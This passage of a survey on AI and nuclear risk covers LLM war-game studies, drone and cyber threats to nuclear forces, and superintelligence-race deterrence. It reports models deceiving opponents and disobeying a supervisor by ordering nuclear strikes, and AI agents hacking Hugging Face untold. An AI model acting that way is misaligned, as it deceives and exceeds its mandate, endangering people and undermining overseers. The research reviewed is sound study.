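A 2025 study of 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o1, gave more worrying results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises the study as finding that models deceived others without being told to, and that some disobeyed a supervisor's commands by ordering nuclear strikes. Models that reasoned longer were no safer.

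### Payne's tournament

Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play each other. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time.

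The side that chose the higher move on the ladder gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the moves was bigger. A large enough lead ended the game. The models received descriptions of the moves but not the scores. Nuclear-level moves carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, which raised the move one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew that the increase was accidental.

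Nine games had no deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
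| Strategic threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The win counts exclude games that a model played against itself, but the percentages include both sides of those games, for a total of 14 appearances per model.

Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but in the middle of the escalation ladder, 70 per cent of its moves went further than it had announced. It often threatened cities but never attacked them. Gemini's moves matched its announcements only half the time.

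No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest move the models made was to return to the start, which they chose 45 times. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves, including signals.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the models to consider telling their opponents that an escalation was unintended, but none did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate attacks. Hotlines exist to clear up this kind of misunderstanding, so a model advising a government during a crisis would need to recommend using one when appropriate.

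### What happened in 95 per cent of games

Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that models launched strikes in 95 per cent of the crises and that nuclear signalling occurred in 95 per cent of games. Both statements come from Payne's paper. At least one side signalled in every game, and both sides did so in 95 per cent. At least one side also reached tactical nuclear use or higher in 95 per cent, or 20 of the 21 games. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played against itself, and neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

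King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the signalling figure in its headline and gives the tactical one further down. Two specialists, Panda and Reddie (2026), mix up the figures in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They give 95 per cent as the share of games in which at least one side signalled, but the share in the King's paper is 100 per cent.

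"Launched" is therefore roughly right, but the true figure may be lower. Payne counts every move scored 450 or more as tactical use, including the two strategic threats, in which nobody fires a weapon. He also mentions that models made strategic threats before any nuclear strike three times. If those threats were in three different games that ended without a strike, models used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent.

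Other reports contain plain mistakes. Computer Weekly gives GPT-5.2's rate of tactical use as 79 per cent, which is Gemini's figure. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports tactical use in about 75 per cent of games. That is close to the average of the three models' rates, but those rates measure how often each model used the weapons, not the share of games in which they were used.

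All-out war occurred only three times in about 650 moves, and two of those were accidents that pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the move it had chosen. Gemini chose all-out war the other time, contrary to a Live Science report that no model did. It made that choice on the fourth turn of a game in which its briefing warned of an imminent attack.

### The effect of deadlines

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight. It reached tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference and each appearance were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000.

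In one game over mineral deposits, the side with more territory after turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 then chose several tactical strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war.

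Payne suspects that OpenAI's training taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation unless defeat was certain, though he acknowledges that nobody outside the company can prove this. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer peaceful answers.

It is also hard to separate the effect of the deadlines from that of their scenarios. The games without a deadline were about alliances and rising powers. In one game with a deadline, each model was told that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". In another, the leader risked imprisonment or execution. A model might escalate because of such a briefing even if it had unlimited time.

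The mineral game is better evidence that deadlines matter, because its briefing did not mention nuclear weapons or national survival. Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario in which nothing enforced the deadline and GPT-5.2 held back, but he gives no figures for them. The best test would be to play each scenario many times, with and without a deadline, and change nothing else.

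### How much the rules decide

Payne's rules reward escalation. A side that concedes loses ground to an opponent that does anything more forceful, which makes it less surprising that no model ever conceded. Nuclear strikes damage both sides' armed forces, but the conditions for victory do not depend on how many civilians die. Strategic threats also gain little territory until someone has used a nuclear weapon, which gives a player another reason to use one.

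The briefings also influenced what the models wrote. The game described Beta's leader as unpredictable, with a style that was "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini repeated that phrase almost word for word. Payne treats Gemini's remarks about its useful reputation for unpredictability as a sign of self-awareness, but Gemini may just have been playing the part it was given.

Payne answers that the three models behaved very differently from one another, even though they all played under the same rules and took both roles. This is a good argument that the choice of model matters, but it does not show how often any of the models would use nuclear weapons under different rules.

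An experiment described in War on the Rocks suggests that the outcome of a simulated crisis depends heavily on the rules. The experimenters expected escalation because of the work of Rivera's team and Payne, but their models found ways out of the crisis. The models also avoided escalation when one country, Red, was given some new tactical nuclear weapons. In both cases, each country had set its own aims. When the experimenters then told Red to settle a long-standing dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

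That result should reassure anyone who thinks models always escalate. It is less reassuring about how officials might use them, because a government in a crisis is likely to have a firm objective, and its staff would probably tell the model what it is.

### Would people do any better?

People also use nuclear weapons in war games. Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by RUSI, a London defence research institute, describes hundreds of simulations of future wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Countries tended to be the first to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a conventional war, even if their survival was not at stake. The strikes were usually limited, and most wars ended in a stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players.

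This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Keay had given the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier war games, so it may have repeated what people had already concluded. Keay wants to use such games to explore how a crisis could develop, not to predict what will happen. He thinks Payne's more abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation.

In its critique, skyresearch objects that Payne's tournament had no human players. The critique gives the wrong number of games for GPT-5.2, but this objection is sound. Payne compares the models with real leaders, who have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945, and suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. But people in a war game also know that no real city will be destroyed. Until people play the game under the same rules, nobody can tell how much of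 the escalation came from the models rather than the game.

Payne adds that the historical record may be misleading, since there have been few nuclear crises and the great powers did not use nuclear weapons in any of them. Human restraint might also fail under enough pressure.

### From players to advisers

Payne and Tong Zhao, a nuclear specialist at Princeton, doubt that any state will give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to TechSpot. Zhao says that major powers already use AI in war games but that it is unclear how much they use it to support real military decisions.

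Computer Weekly reports that the US military already uses Claude outside simulations, with Project Maven, every day. Elon Musk's company xAI has agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Neither report shows that a model advises anyone on nuclear weapons, but both make it easier to imagine an officer asking a model for options in a crisis.

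When a model advises an officer instead of playing a leader, the officer can reject its suggestion, although automation bias may make that less likely. A more useful experiment would give the same crisis to several groups of officers, some with a model's advice and some without, and compare their decisions. It could also show whether the model's list of options leaves out concessions, which officers might then never consider.

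Newer versions have replaced all three of the models Payne tested, so his percentages are already out of date as a description of what armed forces might use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) extends testing beyond escalation to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Payne ran all his games in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (August 2026) examines whether asking in Japanese makes models more restrained.

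*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no method yet exists to verify whether an advanced model will cause catastrophic escalation in military use. Armed forces could still test for the weaknesses these games have revealed. Before using a model in crisis planning, they could ask it the same question with and without a deadline, with a different objective, and in another language. If its advice changed from restraint to a nuclear strike, they would have good reason not to use it.

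## Conventional AI weapons and cyberattacks that reach nuclear forces

In Payne's war games, the models mistook accidental escalation for deliberate attack. Governments could make a similar mistake in a real war, because a strike on conventional forces can also damage the satellites, radars, bases and networks that nuclear forces depend on. This entanglement is dangerous even if AI has no part in nuclear decisions, and AI adds to the danger by making long-range strikes and cyberattacks cheaper and more common.

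### How a conventional strike can look like a nuclear one

In *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), James Acton, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, uses American early-warning satellites to illustrate the problem. The satellites watch for nuclear missiles, but they also alert the defences that shoot down conventional ones. If those defences were working well in a war with China, Beijing would have a sound military reason to attack the satellites. American officers would see only that someone was blinding the system that warns of a nuclear attack. Acton wrote that the United States would soon depend on just six such satellites, with a few ground-based radars as backup.

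Acton's *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) describes three ways this could lead to nuclear war. First, a state that feared losing its nuclear weapons might use them. Second, a state might mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". Third, the "damage-limitation window" applies mainly to the United States, which plans to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as it can if a war turns nuclear. If its leaders thought they were about to lose the sensors and communications this requires, they might attack early. Acton doubts that such an attack could disarm Russia or China, but leaders might not understand how likely it was to fail.

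The invented warning system described earlier shows why losing one sensor matters. With the daily chance of an attack at 1 in 100, about 91 per cent of its alarms were real. If a working radar then showed nothing, the chance that the alarm was real would fall to about 9 per cent. But if a conventional strike had destroyed the radar, the chance would stay at 91 per cent, because the strike would have removed the evidence that could have lowered it.

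Officers have often needed such evidence. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week.

Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, argues that the risk is growing because conventional weapons can reach more targets, armed forces increasingly use the same equipment for nuclear and conventional operations, and the United States cut its backup systems after the Cold War to save money. The United States, Russia and China also all plan to attack an enemy's command systems in a conventional war. Acton studied only the United States' rivalries with Russia and China, but he thinks the same risks probably exist between other nuclear-armed states.

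### What AI changes

None of this depends on AI, but AI can make such strikes more likely. Software can pick out targets in drone and satellite images faster than specialists can check whether each one has a nuclear role. Drones that navigate and recognise targets by themselves can keep going after jamming cuts their radio link, so they can attack bases far behind the front.

Numbers matter too. If each weapon has a chance e of hitting a nuclear site by mistake, the chance of at least one such hit from n weapons is

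P = 1 − (1 − e)^n

If e were 1 in 1,000 (an invented value), launching 50 weapons would give about a 5 per cent chance of at least one accident, and launching 1,000 would give about a 63 per cent chance. Cheap autonomous weapons, launched in large numbers, could therefore make accidents common even if each weapon were quite reliable.

It can also be hard to tell who launched a small drone, especially if it took off inside the country it attacked. Kempkey and colleagues add that an autonomous weapon might attack a major power's forces without authorisation, leaving that power to guess whether anyone had ordered it.

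New command networks may also increase entanglement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes the Pentagon's plan for a network that would use AI to sort information from all the armed services and would also connect to NC3. Such a network could get warnings to commanders sooner, but it would give an enemy in a conventional war a reason to attack a network with nuclear functions.

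### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with drones hidden in wooden cabins on lorries. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the attack used 117 drones. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20, of which perhaps ten were beyond repair. The aircraft hit included Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles, though Russia had been using them to fire conventional ones at Ukrainian cities.

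AI seems to have played a supporting role. People spent about 18 months planning the operation, chose the targets and flew the drones remotely. The drones' range came more from the lorries that carried them than from their software. According to the security service, some drones lost their signal and switched to AI software that followed a planned route. Outsiders cannot confirm how many did so, or whether any of them hit an aircraft.

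Russia called the attack terrorism and promised to repair the aircraft. Putin told Trump that he would have to respond, and a few days later Russia fired more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles at Ukraine. Russia is not known to have changed the alert level of its nuclear forces, although its published doctrine allows nuclear use in response to attacks on critical sites that would undermine its ability to retaliate.

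This attack did not come close to doing that. Kristensen and Korda estimate that only about 200 of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed warheads are at bomber bases, and that the rest are on missiles, which the drones did not threaten. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to fear a Ukrainian nuclear strike. The case shows that a nuclear power can lose part of its nuclear force without using the rest, but it is a poor test of how a nuclear power would respond to a warning it misinterpreted.

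An earlier attack came closer to what Acton feared. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that detects incoming nuclear missiles. American officials told Kyiv they were concerned. Russia had other radars and did not respond with nuclear threats, but in a war with the United States it would have had more reason to wonder whether a nuclear attack would follow.

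### Four days of fighting between India and Pakistan

After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck nine sites in Pakistan on 7 May 2025. The political scientist Christopher Clary reconstructs what followed in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). That night Pakistan appears to have sent drones against military sites in India, but its spokesmen denied it. The next morning India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars with Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones. India considered this a proportionate reply, but Pakistanis who believed their government's denial saw it as a new and unprovoked attack.

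Harpy and Harop drones are loitering munitions, which circle over an area searching for a target and then dive into it. The Harpy, in service since the 1990s, homes in on radar signals without human approval. It matches signals by fixed rules, so it is autonomous but not AI in the modern sense. The Harop also has a camera that lets an operator guide it.

On 10 May India struck at least 11 Pakistani military sites, including the Nur Khan air base near the capital. People chose the targets for the larger weapons, which were cruise missiles and rockets. The offices that plan Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons are more than a kilometre from the base. Clary argues that India was sending a political message and remained several steps away from a nuclear target, but he acknowledges that nobody knows whether Pakistan understood it that way. Pakistan's foreign minister said the attack on Nur Khan left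 "no option but to retaliate", according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld.

Pakistan used drones and conventional ballistic missiles that night, with little visible effect. Early in the morning its military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said no meeting was scheduled. The two countries agreed on a ceasefire that afternoon. The announcement may have been a nuclear signal, perhaps intended mainly to get Washington's attention.

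General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior officer at the time, later described how close the fighting came to continuing. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, quotes him as saying he approved more air strikes after Pakistan had asked for talks. He also said Pakistan was "blind" to the results of its own attacks and was searching for satellite images of them. If he is right, Pakistan's leaders did not know what their attacks had achieved when they had to decide whether to keep fighting.

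### Did India attack nuclear infrastructure?

Kimball warns in his September 2026 editorial that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear infrastructure and provoke a nuclear response. He adds that "India launched such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan," which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

SIPRI's researchers concluded that India struck bases that probably had nuclear roles. But there is no public evidence that AI chose those bases, or that India was trying to damage Pakistan's nuclear forces.

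Pakistan is believed to have stored nuclear weapons in the Kirana Hills, about 10 kilometres from the city of Sargodha. A possible Indian strike there is the only known case that might have involved both an autonomous weapon and a nuclear site. In May 2025 the Indian air force denied hitting the hills. Clary found almost no evidence of a strike, and one of the circulating videos came from another conflict. Damien Symon, who analyses satellite images, later found signs of an impact in a picture taken that June. He placed it on the side of a hill with "nothing of value", according to RNA Media (2025), a small Indian outlet.

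In August 2026 Chauhan said that India had sent many loitering munitions to look for radars around Sargodha, and that one that found no target after about two hours "must have come and hit one of those hills" (Hindustan Times, *India didn't target Pakistan's Kirana Hills; loitering munition hit it inadvertently*, 2026). His "must have" suggests that he inferred this from pictures of smoke in the Pakistani media, not from a record of where the weapon fell, although The Tribune's *Former CDS's Kirana Hills remarks raise questions on India's Operation Sindoor* (2026) treats his account as confirmation of a strike.

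Pakistan rejected his account and insisted that no strategic site had been compromised, according to The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills?* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency had already ruled out a release of radiation, though a small warhead could easily hit a hillside without causing one. An accidental hit is therefore plausible but unproven.

If it happened, the accident would support Kimball's broader worry better than a deliberate attack would. Operators can keep a loitering munition away from a nuclear site only if they know about the site and program the weapon to avoid it. India and Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear installations every January and have promised not to attack them. But the lists are confidential, and neither country is likely to list a secret warhead store.

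### Intruders in a command network

Cyberattacks create the same uncertainty without an explosion. A spy and a saboteur both need access to a network, so officers who discover an intruder in their nuclear communications may not be able to tell which they have found. Acton warns that a government could mistake espionage in its early-warning system for a destructive attack. Even after removing the intruder, officers might no longer trust their screens. They would also have little reason to believe the other side's assurance that it was only spying, since a government preparing an attack would say the same.

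AI is making intrusion easier. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. It estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. These results predate the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

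Those agents also raise a new attribution problem, because nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. If a government's AI agent broke into a rival's command network without being told to, the government could truthfully deny ordering the intrusion, but the rival would have little reason to believe it.

Such an intrusion would be much harder than any of the tests. Nuclear networks are largely separate from the internet, and no public evidence shows that AI has broken into one. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses first, and Acton thought the balance in cyber operations could shift towards defence, even if attackers kept an advantage. He suggested an international norm against any cyber interference with command systems, but admitted it would be very hard to define and put into practice. States would have to give up a valuable source of intelligence, including intelligence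 that might reassure them.

### Do cheap drones favour the defender?

If defenders can stop most drones at low cost, drones may pose little threat to nuclear bases. India's air defences seem to have stopped several waves of Pakistani drones in May 2025 with little damage on the ground. Kempkey and colleagues think the war in Ukraine has arguably favoured defence too, though they warn that AI could reverse this.

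The same fighting also shows how drones that achieve little alone can help heavier weapons get through. On 10 May India sent decoys and radar-hunting drones along with its missiles, and most of the strikes got through. Clary suggests that the earlier drone attacks had weakened Pakistan's defences, partly because crews may have used their radars less, to avoid giving away their position.

Success at the front is also weak evidence of success against bases far behind it. Ukraine's attack on the bombers worked because Russia had parked them in the open and did not expect drones so far from the border. Shelters, nets and better guards would make a repeat harder and cost far less than a bomber.

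Small drones carry too little explosive to destroy a missile silo and cannot reach a submerged submarine, but they can wreck a parked bomber, a radar or a communications mast. For a country with silos or submarines, they therefore threaten its ability to detect an attack and send orders more than its ability to retaliate. Acton's argument applies to this threat to warning and communications.

Better defences can also create problems. In August 2026 India practised shooting down drones as part of its plan for a national air shield. CISS, a Pakistani research institute, argues that such a shield would have serious consequences for Pakistan. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) projects that Pakistan's arsenal will level off unless India significantly expands its own or builds up its conventional forces further.

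### Why neither conflict turned nuclear

The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* notes that countries have struck weapons with both nuclear and conventional roles without starting a nuclear war. It argues that entanglement may even deter attacks, because an attacker cannot be sure how many nuclear targets there are and may decide that hitting a dual-use weapon is too risky. India and Ukraine struck anyway, which shows that this restraint has limits.

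Fear of nuclear war seems to have worked better at ending the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan than at preventing it. *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), by the British research group BASIC, draws on the idea that each side trusts the other not to force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear escalation. Clary found that both governments limited their attacks and made fewer open nuclear threats than in many of their earlier crises.

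Both outcomes are evidence against the idea that any strike on a nuclear-linked base is likely to start a nuclear war, but they are weaker evidence that the risk is small. If each conflict had carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, there would still have been an 81 per cent chance that neither led to it. Neither conflict is known to have left a nuclear power unable to detect an attack or send orders to its forces, which is the situation Acton considers most dangerous.

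A government can make that situation less likely without waiting for a treaty. Acton proposed placing 20 or 30 small warning sensors on satellites built for other purposes. Each would be less capable than a large dedicated satellite, but an enemy would have to destroy many of them to disable the system. He also wanted a senior official to check war plans and weapons purchases for the risk of unintended escalation. For autonomous weapons, that official could first check where each one will come down if it finds no target.

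## The race to superintelligence and the fear of losing the nuclear deterrent

The scenarios that worry Acton begin in the middle of a war, but the race to superintelligence could give a nuclear state a reason to start one. If a state expected the first country to build superintelligence to be able to disarm its rivals, it would have reason to stop a rival's project before it succeeded, by sabotage, threats or an attack, even if that expectation was wrong.

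*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives the best-known version of the argument. Hendrycks co-wrote the 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, Schmidt chaired the American AI commission, and Wang is a technology executive. The paper describes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower others even while their nuclear deterrents still worked, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecked their infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would defeat the deterrents as well. The leading state might locate every enemy submarine and mobile launcher, or build a missile shield that nothing could get through. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, adds the possibility of a weapon that disables enemy command systems, so that no launch order would reach the missiles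 even if they survived.

Nobody has built any of these weapons, and the argument depends on how fast AI could invent them. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up AI development only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. A navy needs longer than that to design and build a new submarine, so a rival might have no time to adapt.

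*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the American AI policy institute IAPS, examines the premise that China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. An American project could also threaten China if it failed and its builders lost control of the system.

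### Why a promise may not be enough

The leading state could promise not to use superintelligence against anyone, but it could not bind itself to keep that promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. War harms both sides, so two states should normally prefer a deal to a fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explained that one reason they may still fail to agree is that a state that is growing stronger cannot commit not to use its strength later. Robert Powell developed the idea in later work on large, rapid shifts in power. Preventive war becomes attractive to the declining state when it expects to lose more from the shift than from fighting now.

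Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every kind of thinking. If people believe that AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, states have an incentive to go to war to stop their adversaries from getting it. They find this incentive especially plausible if the adversaries cannot credibly promise restraint.

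Suppose state A is close to superintelligence and state B is not. Let q be the chance, in B's opinion, that A will gain a decisive advantage if B does nothing. An attack on A's data centres has a chance s of preventing this. L is what B would lose if A succeeded, and C is the expected cost of the attack to B. Attacking pays if

q × s × L > C

In this example with invented numbers, everything B values is worth 100, q is 50 per cent and s is 80 per cent. B would lose 10 in a conventional war. If A has nuclear weapons, B also sees a 20 per cent chance that the war turns nuclear, in which case B would lose another 90. B's expected loss from war then rises to 10 + 0.2 × 90, or 28.

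| Situation | B's loss if A succeeds | Expected benefit of attacking | Expected cost of attacking | Does B attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state has nuclear weapons | 90 | 36 | 10 | Yes |
| Both have them, and B expects its deterrent to survive | 20 | 8 | 28 | No |
| Both have them, and B expects to lose its deterrent | 90 | 36 | 28 | Yes |

Nuclear weapons can therefore either discourage B from attacking or give it a reason to attack. A's weapons make an attack almost three times as harmful to B. B's own weapons limit what it could lose if it doesn't attack, because A might become far richer but still could not safely invade. But if B expects superintelligence to cancel its deterrent, it stands to lose nearly everything, and risking nuclear war can look like the better choice. B also has a reason to act soon, since its threats are credible only while its weapons still work.

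B acts on guesses, so if it expects to lose its deterrent, it will attack whenever it thinks A's chance of success is above 39 per cent, even if the true chance is zero. It will hold back if it thinks the risk of nuclear war is above about 29 per cent.

A would gladly offer B a deal to avoid the attack. The deal would only have to cut B's possible loss from 90 to below 70 to remove B's reason to strike. But once A had superintelligence, it could break the deal, and B could no longer punish it.

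The calculation overstates the case for an attack because it assumes that a successful one would stop A permanently. A could rebuild its data centres, and B would then face the same choice again, against an enemy with more reason to hide its work.

### Could superintelligence disarm a nuclear state?

Fearon, whose theory explains why a state might attack, doubts that superintelligence would cancel nuclear deterrence. His essay appears in a collection from RAND and Perry World House, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AGI would not give a state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike, or a perfect defence against the weapons that survived, because both tasks are extremely complex and nobody could test a solution under real conditions. The rival could also use decoys,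 move its weapons at random, keep its command systems off outside networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. Fearon worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons.

The physical limits on finding submarines support him. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason to distrust any confident forecast, including one that a disarming strike would work.

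This uncertainty makes B more likely to attack before A reaches superintelligence, because B cannot be sure that its weapons will go on protecting it. Once A has superintelligence, the same uncertainty helps deter A, because its leaders would have to risk their own cities on a plan that nobody had tried.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, extends the earlier reports' warning about mistaken beliefs to AGI. Miles Brundage, also a contributor, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent. Fearon's argument can therefore be correct and still fail to prevent a war, because the leaders of the state that is falling behind have to believe it, and they have the most to lose if he is wrong.

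### Would a state really go to war to stop an AI project?

Hendrycks and his co-authors cite two precedents from the early nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. These cases show that people consider preventive war when they fear a shift in power, but neither led to an attack. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, a contrast the model predicts.

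Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that an AI race would lead to preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over activity that looks harmless. On the last point, they cite a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack.

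They still think such a war is possible. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to prevent a shift in power that it considered unacceptable. Leaders might take a similar risk if they could see that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also more easily become a war if both sides thought those chips would decide the future balance of power.

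Their first reason for doubt may not last, because leaders who dismiss superintelligence today could change their minds within months if AI started to produce new weapons. The two states' nuclear weapons are a more durable restraint, though they may deter open attacks more than hidden ones. Mueller points out that an attack on an AI project could be sabotage, hacking or assassination, and that the victim might never be able to prove who did it.

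### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear states hold back because each can destroy the other. Under MAIM, a state would have little to gain from trying to dominate the world through AI, because it would expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished.

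They describe a series of increasingly forceful measures:

1. **Espionage.** Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders tamper with the model or its training data, or hackers quietly make the training go badly.
3. **Open cyberattack.** The attacker disables a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. **Physical attack.** Missiles or other weapons hit the data centre itself.
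5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Their main precedent for the second step is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. It shows that covert sabotage of a well-guarded project is possible, but its effect was limited. Iran recovered and later enriched far more uranium.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think it would be very hard for a state to protect its AI project. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could attack during construction. In 2024, a US congressional commission on China proposed an American programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. Hendrycks and his co-authors object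 that satellites would easily spot the site and China would have years to act.

They claim that MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI powers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says only that MAIM may arise by default. It adds that the threat might work without any attacks, because states would police their own companies to avoid provoking a rival.

In the model, B would probably prefer sabotage to missiles. Suppose a covert cyberattack has only a 30 per cent chance of success, but costs 1 and carries a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war. Its expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.3 × 90, or 13.5, and its expected cost is 2.8. B's expected net gain is therefore 10.7, compared with 8 for the missile attack.

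Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how this preference could disappear. Companies will improve their security as the stakes rise, perhaps with AI that finds and repairs its own weaknesses. If better security cut the cyberattack's chance of success to 5 per cent, its expected benefit would fall to about 2.3, which is less than its cost. The missile attack would then be the only option with a benefit greater than its cost. Measures that protect AI projects from hackers could therefore make the standoff more dangerous. Hendrycks and his co-authors want companies to guard their most advanced models against terrorists, and such precautions could also keep out foreign saboteurs.

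Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise other objections to MAIM. It works only if leaders already believe that rivals will attack a project that goes too far, and nobody has agreed what counts as too far. A state might bomb a data centre because it wrongly thought its rival was training a dangerous system there. Destroying a few large data centres also cannot stop the progress that comes from better algorithms and chips. If developers learn to spread training across many small sites, there may be no obvious target left.

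The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak on this last point. A missile silo built in 1970 still served the same purpose in 1980, and both superpowers knew roughly what it could do. But the computing power needed for a dangerous AI system may fall every year, so the two sides would have to keep changing what they watched and what they threatened.

To maintain the standoff, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside the centres. They also suggest agreements not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that sabotage could buy time but is unlikely to stop AI progress permanently. They cannot say whether sabotage carries a higher risk of nuclear war than an unrestrained race.

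### The case against racing

A state could instead try to win the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States must stay ahead because an authoritarian state with superintelligence might impose a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. He added that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to make its systems safe, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

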